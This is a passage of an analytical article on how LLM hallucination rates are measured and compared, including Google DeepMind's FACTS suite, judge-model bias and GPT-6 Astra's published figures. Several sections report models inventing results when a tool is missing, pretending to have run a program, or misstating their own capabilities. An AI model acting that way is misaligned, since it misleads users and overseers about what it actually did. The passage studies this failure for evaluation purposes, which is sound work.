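The two companies also report missing tools under different headings. Anthropic's tests appear under hallucinations, but OpenAI reports the broken search tool under deception, in the part of its card on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The hallucinations section of OpenAI's card covers a different test, which uses conversations where users had flagged factual errors. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and omits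 even the number of test items. A reader who looks only for a "hallucination rate" in both cards would find missing tools counted in only one.

### Why the usual tests miss this failure

A summarization test always supplies the article. Vectara's prompt lets models decline if the text is unusable, but the test doesn't measure what a model does when a promised file is missing. The detector also needs a source to compare with the summary, so it couldn't check a summary of a missing contract.

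A closed-book quiz also has no files or tools, but its questions don't depend on them. A model can answer "Who received this award in 2010?" from memory, and the grader has a reference answer. But a model can't recall the number of rows in a private database, and the grader can't look it up. If a model invents a count, the record of which tools it had and which ones ran shows the invention, but a quiz grader never sees that record.

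Claude's results show that factual knowledge does little to prevent hallucination when a tool is missing. Among Claude models before Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy on two closed-book tests in Anthropic's card, with about 41% on a set of hard questions and 46% on SimpleQA Verified, but it hallucinated on 74% of prompts with a missing tool. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model that knows far fewer facts, hallucinated on 38% of those prompts, the lowest rate in that group. Haiku also abstains readily on AA-Omniscience, so a general willingness to admit limits may help with both closed-book questions and missing tools. But a low closed-book hallucination rate is at most weak evidence that a model will handle missing tools well, because a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still pretend to have run a program.

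## One model, several settings: the FACTS suite and faulty comparisons

Most of the tests described so far cover one setting, so comparing settings has usually meant comparing different studies. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests the same models in several settings. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models on answering from memory (Parametric), with web search (Search), from a supplied document (Grounding) and about images (Multimodal). Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best average score, failed 31.0% of the Grounding tasks but only 23.6% of the Parametric questions, so it did worse with a supplied document than from memory.

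### What each part tests

- *Parametric (2,104 questions):* short closed-book questions on subjects that people look up, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. Wikipedia contains every answer. The team kept a question only if five open-weight models all failed it.
- *Search (1,884 questions):* questions that usually require several facts, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine.
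- *Grounding:* requests for a long answer based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens, with an instruction to use nothing else.
- *Multimodal (1,522 questions):* questions about a picture, such as the genus of a butterfly in a photograph.

Gemini models grade the Parametric and Search answers against reference answers. For Multimodal, people wrote a list of facts for each picture, and a judge model passes an answer only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the picture or in common knowledge. For Grounding, two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check whether the document supports everything in the answer. They also fail answers that are too vague to meet the request, whereas cautious summaries can still do well on Vectara's hallucination rate.

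Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples. Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, runs the tests and keeps the other examples private so that developers can't train on them. The table gives the success rates of four models:

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
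| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

Subtracting these figures from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because declined questions also count as failures. On Search, Opus 4.5 declined 16.9% of the questions and answered about 10% wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher but gave slightly more false answers, declining 4.4% and answering about 12% wrongly. Declined questions make a larger difference on Parametric. GPT-5 mini got only 16.0% of the questions right but declined 67.6%, so it answered about 16% wrongly, compared with 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

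The best scores had risen slightly by March 2026, when Doroshenko's newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on Parametric (78.9%) and Search (85.6%), and GPT-5.2 as the leader on Grounding (76.2%). The older Gemini 2.5 Pro still led on Multimodal.

Google built the suite, and a Google model came first, so the choice of judges matters. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades with those of a panel that included o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of the models didn't change.

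### Why a document can produce more failures than memory

Sampling error can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's result, since the margins of error are about two points on each test and the gap is more than seven. Grok 4, o3 and GPT-4.1 also failed more often on Grounding than on Parametric. The other 11 models did better with a document, some of them much better. Opus 4.5, for example, failed 38% of the Grounding tasks and 69% of the Parametric questions.

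The main reason is probably the unit of grading. As with Vectara's summaries, one unsupported claim fails a whole Grounding answer, while a Parametric answer contains only one fact. Suppose a Grounding answer makes 20 claims, each with the same independent risk of being unsupported. A risk of only 1.8% per claim is enough to produce a failure rate of 31%:

1 − 0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.30

On that assumption, Gemini 3 Pro would be wrong about one claim in 55 when it has a document and about one question in four or five when it relies on memory. Its risk of error per fact would be far lower with the document, although its published failure rate is higher.

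The judges contribute too. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers that people had already rated, and the published precision and recall allow the counts to be reconstructed:

| | Answers rejected | Rejected although people accepted them | Bad answers caught, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 68 (21%) | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 (23%) | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 115 (36%) | 69 | 46 |

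Both judges pass many bad answers, but GPT-5 wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes. If the judges made the same kinds of mistakes on Gemini 3 Pro's answers, its failure rate of 31.0% would be about 25% by the human raters' standard, very close to its 23.6% on Parametric. It could be lower still, because the judges may have failed some of the answers for vagueness. The estimate is rough, but the order of Gemini 3 Pro's two rates could depend on who judges the answers.

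The way the questions were selected should lower Parametric scores relative to Grounding scores. Parametric includes only questions that five models got wrong, while the people who wrote the Grounding tasks avoided anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro still did better on Parametric because it recalls far more facts than the other models. Its Parametric score was 13 points higher than the next best model's.

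### Models change rank between memory and documents

Since the same 15 models took both tests, their two rankings can be compared directly. These are some of the largest moves, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as an exception:

| Model | Rank on Parametric | Rank on Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 7 |

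The model rankings on Parametric and Grounding have a Spearman correlation of 0.28, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. With only 15 models, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.7, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Some of the mismatch is because Parametric's scoring favors guessing. When the models are ranked instead by their share of wrong answers, so that abstention doesn't count against them, the correlation with Grounding rises to 0.43. The correlation between Search and Grounding is only 0.04.

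Small differences in rank mean little here, since second, third and fourth place on Grounding are less than a point apart. But o3's drop from fourth to fourteenth is much too large to be chance. Cheng and colleagues don't explain it. One possible explanation is that o3 makes more claims per answer, which OpenAI suggested was the reason for the model's PersonQA results.

Models also rank differently on FACTS Grounding than on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book leaderboard from another company. In November 2025, only four of the 40 models on AA-Omniscience had a positive net score, according to The Decoder. Of the 15 models on FACTS Grounding, these four came 4th (Gemini 3 Pro), 9th (Claude Opus 4.1), 10th (Grok 4) and 11th (GPT-5.1). GPT-5, which gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience, came 3rd.

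The judges may have influenced the Grounding ranks as well, because models tend to favor their own output. Cheng and colleagues used one judge from Google and one from OpenAI to limit this bias. The top four models on Grounding are three Gemini models and GPT-5. But favoritism toward a company's models can't fully explain the ranks, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last.

### GPT-6 Astra's figures side by side

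FACTS is unusual in giving one model's results in several settings under a single name. More often, a reader has to collect them from different places. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a good example:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Denominator | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | A wrong answer from memory | Questions not answered correctly | 92% | 51% |
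| The same answers, recalculated | A wrong answer from memory | All questions | about 39% | about 19% |
| OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | Probably a false claim about the model's own abilities | Not stated | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's broken search tool | Not admitting that the tool is missing | Tasks that need a search | ten times Astra's rate | not stated |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested both models at their highest reasoning effort. The second row is an estimate. On the September leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave Astra net scores of 44 and 43 at two lower effort settings. If its score at maximum effort was about the same, a hallucination rate of 51% implies that Astra answered roughly 62% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was four points less accurate, so it answered about 58% correctly. It gave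 wrong answers to 92% of the rest.

OpenAI published the 4.2% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, as the score on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The post doesn't define the benchmark, but the results table lists it under alignment, beside tests of whether a model exceeds its permissions. The accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra made fewer misleading claims about what it can do. OpenAI also writes that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its capabilities and available tools. That is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2, which is 2.9, while the coding and broken-search tests described earlier have ratios of four and ten.

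The 4.2% therefore most likely measures how often Astra misdescribes itself, for example by offering to monitor a website when it can't. If so, it belongs with the missing-tool tests rather than with AA-Omniscience, because a model could score 0% on it and still get historical dates wrong.

OpenAI's system card includes a hallucination test that uses ChatGPT conversations users had flagged for factual errors. It measures how many of the model's new responses contain any error and how many repeat the flagged one. Astra did better than Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, where they should be much lower, because the conversations were chosen as especially prone to hallucination.

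The way OpenAI collected these conversations may also favor a new model. They come from users of earlier models, so each contains a mistake that an earlier model made. A new model that made as many mistakes overall, but different ones, would tend to avoid the flagged errors. If some of the conversations came from Sol, this could explain part of Astra's lead.

Astra does better than Sol on all of these tests, but its advantage ranges from a little under twofold to tenfold because the tests count different failures.

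### Ranking two models by figures from different settings

Astra's 4.2% does not measure factual accuracy, although the blog post *GPT-6 Astra Review* labels it "Factual reliability". A reader who accepts that label and compares the figure with the 73% hallucination rate reported elsewhere for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could conclude that Fable 5.1 hallucinates 17 times as often as Astra.

The 73% comes from AA-Omniscience, where Astra's rate is 51%. Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of all questions wrongly, and Astra about 19%. Fable 5.1 also answered more questions correctly, and their net scores were almost the same. The ratio of 17 mostly reflects the difference between questions about a model's abilities and hard questions about the world.

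The same mistake is possible within FACTS. GPT-5's 30% failure rate on Grounding is lower than Grok 4's 41% on Parametric, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is more accurate on closed-book questions. On Parametric, the closed-book test, Grok 4 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5.

### Crediting search for a gap between two sets of questions

With the legal research tools, 15 points of the apparent gain from a database came from comparing two different studies. It is easy to make a similar error with FACTS, even though one team ran the whole suite. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the paper, adds in its headline that the benchmark "Shows Search Tools Help".

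It is tempting to measure the help by subtracting a model's Parametric score from its Search score. But the questions differ, and the results are erratic:

| Model | Parametric | Search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 7.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 29.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 42.6 points |
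| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 51.9 points |

Subtracting a model's closed-book score from its search score in the FACTS suite doesn't show how much a search engine helps, because the two tests measure different skills: memory for single facts and multi-step research. If it did, search would add almost nothing to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and 52 points to GPT-5 mini's.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the true gain on the Search questions must be much larger than 29 points. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that this model answered correctly without search, so its closed-book score on the remaining questions is close to zero by design. With search it reached 60.0%. (That figure overstates the benefit on ordinary questions, for the same reason.)

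The paper also includes a fair comparison, though for older models. About half of the Search questions come from a group that replaces a name with a description, so that "the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Before the later filtering, the Gemini models of the time got 30% of this group right without search and 38% with it. The headline is right that search helped, but the gain on those questions was eight points, not the difference you would get by subtracting a score on one test from a score on the other.

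### Mistaking a new measurement for a better or worse model

OpenAI's hallucination rate for Astra halved and then doubled within about a day of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post:

| Copy of the post | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, up to 3:11 p.m. | 12.2% | 4.2% | 2.9 |
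| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 9.4% | 2% | 4.7 |
| September 4 | 12.2% | 4.2% | 2.9 |

Nobody had released a new model in those hours. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Variation of that size hardly matters for a score of 70%, but it is as large as a 4.2% rate itself. A reader who took Sol's figure from the first copy and Astra's from the second would find a sixfold improvement. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should report what has changed in a test whenever they revise a result.

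The same answers can score much lower when the judges change. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the Grounding test in January 2025. The version in the December suite has the same tasks, but Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judge models with two newer ones and revised the judges' instructions. On the 320 answers that people had rated, people rejected 21%, the old judges with the old instructions rejected 14% on average, and the new judges with the new instructions rejected 30%. A model's score could therefore fall from 86% to 70% between the two versions even if its answers were exactly the same.

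Compared with human raters, the old judges were too lenient and the new ones are too strict. Cheng and colleagues still had good reason to switch, because the new judges are somewhat better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. But the change means that scores from the two versions can't be treated as a single trend. The same applies to the two versions of AA-Omniscience.

Changing the setting can have an even larger effect. Between April and July 2025, o3's published hallucination rate on PersonQA fell from 33% to 2.4%, mostly because OpenAI had turned on the browser.

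### Quoting one overall rate

Press coverage often reduces these results to one number. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra's "hallucination rate" fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but doesn't describe the test. VentureBeat presented the best FACTS average as a 70% "factuality ceiling", and Hacks/Hackers told readers that the best models get facts wrong about one time in three.

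The one-in-three figure is 100% minus Gemini 3 Pro's average score of 68.8%. It includes false statements, but also abstentions, vague answers and picture descriptions that left out an essential fact. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 12% of the Search questions and 22% of the Parametric ones, and both sets consist of questions that other models had failed. The Multimodal test also lowers the average, which would be 76.4% without it, so the "ceiling" is higher for someone who never uploads pictures.

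An average can also make very different models look alike. Overall, o3 scored 52.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.3%, but o3 was 26 points better from memory and Opus 4.5 was 26 points better with a document. The average gives no reason to prefer either model, although one was clearly better for most jobs. Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four tests separately and offer the average for convenience.

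### An overall rate weighted by use

A single figure can still be useful, because people use a chatbot for many things in a day and may want to know how often it will mislead them overall. The FACTS average gives each test a weight of one quarter, which assumes that a quarter of a person's questions are about pictures. Weights based on actual use would be better than arbitrary equal weights.

The calculation is simple. If w is the share of a person's requests that fall in a setting, and r is the share of responses in that setting that fail, the overall rate is the sum of the products:

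overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

The FACTS results for o3 and Opus 4.5 are an example. Suppose one person mostly asks quick questions without search, while another mostly works with documents. The failure rates below count only wrong answers for memory and search, but all failed answers for documents.

| | Memory | Search | Document | Overall, o3 | Overall, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, o3 | 41% | 18% | 64% | | |
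| Failure rate, Opus 4.5 | 56% | 10% | 38% | | |
| First person's requests | 80% | 10% | 10% | 41% | 49% |
| Second person's requests | 10% | 30% | 60% | 48% | 31% |

o3 suits the first person better, and Opus 4.5 suits the second. Both should expect lower rates in practice, because the tests use difficult questions. A weighted figure is useful to someone whose mix of requests resembles the weights, but it can lead anyone else to choose the wrong model.

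Changes in the mix of settings can also hide progress. Suppose a model fails 20% of the requests it answers from memory and 5% of those it answers with search, and it searches for 80% of all requests. Its overall failure rate is 8%. An update lowers the two rates to 18% and 4%, but the new version searches for only half of all requests. The overall rate rises to 11%, although the model has improved in both settings. Anyone who publishes a weighted rate would therefore need to publish the weights and the separate rates too.

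A company can also avoid choosing weights by testing a random sample of real requests, in which each setting appears as often as it does in use. OpenAI has done something close to this, using prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 system card, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect when it could reason at length, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Even on realistic prompts, then, the hallucination rate can be about seven times higher when it counts responses with major errors instead of incorrect claims. Both figures are also averages over ChatGPT's users, and a law firm or a hospital would have a different mix of requests.

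To calculate such a rate for a particular group, a researcher would need to know:

- how many requests the model answered from memory, with search or from an uploaded document, recorded separately for each model, because models differ in how readily they search;
- how rare the facts in each setting were and how long the answers ran, so that the test questions could match them;
- how often a file, a tool or the needed information was missing;
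- what an error cost, since a wrong film title and a wrong drug dose would otherwise count the same.

Providers can get most of the first three from their logs, but not the last. The sample would have to be random, because conversations that users flag contain only the errors they noticed. Requests about private documents are also hard to grade, because the grader needs to see the document, and the people with the most sensitive documents are the least likely to share them.
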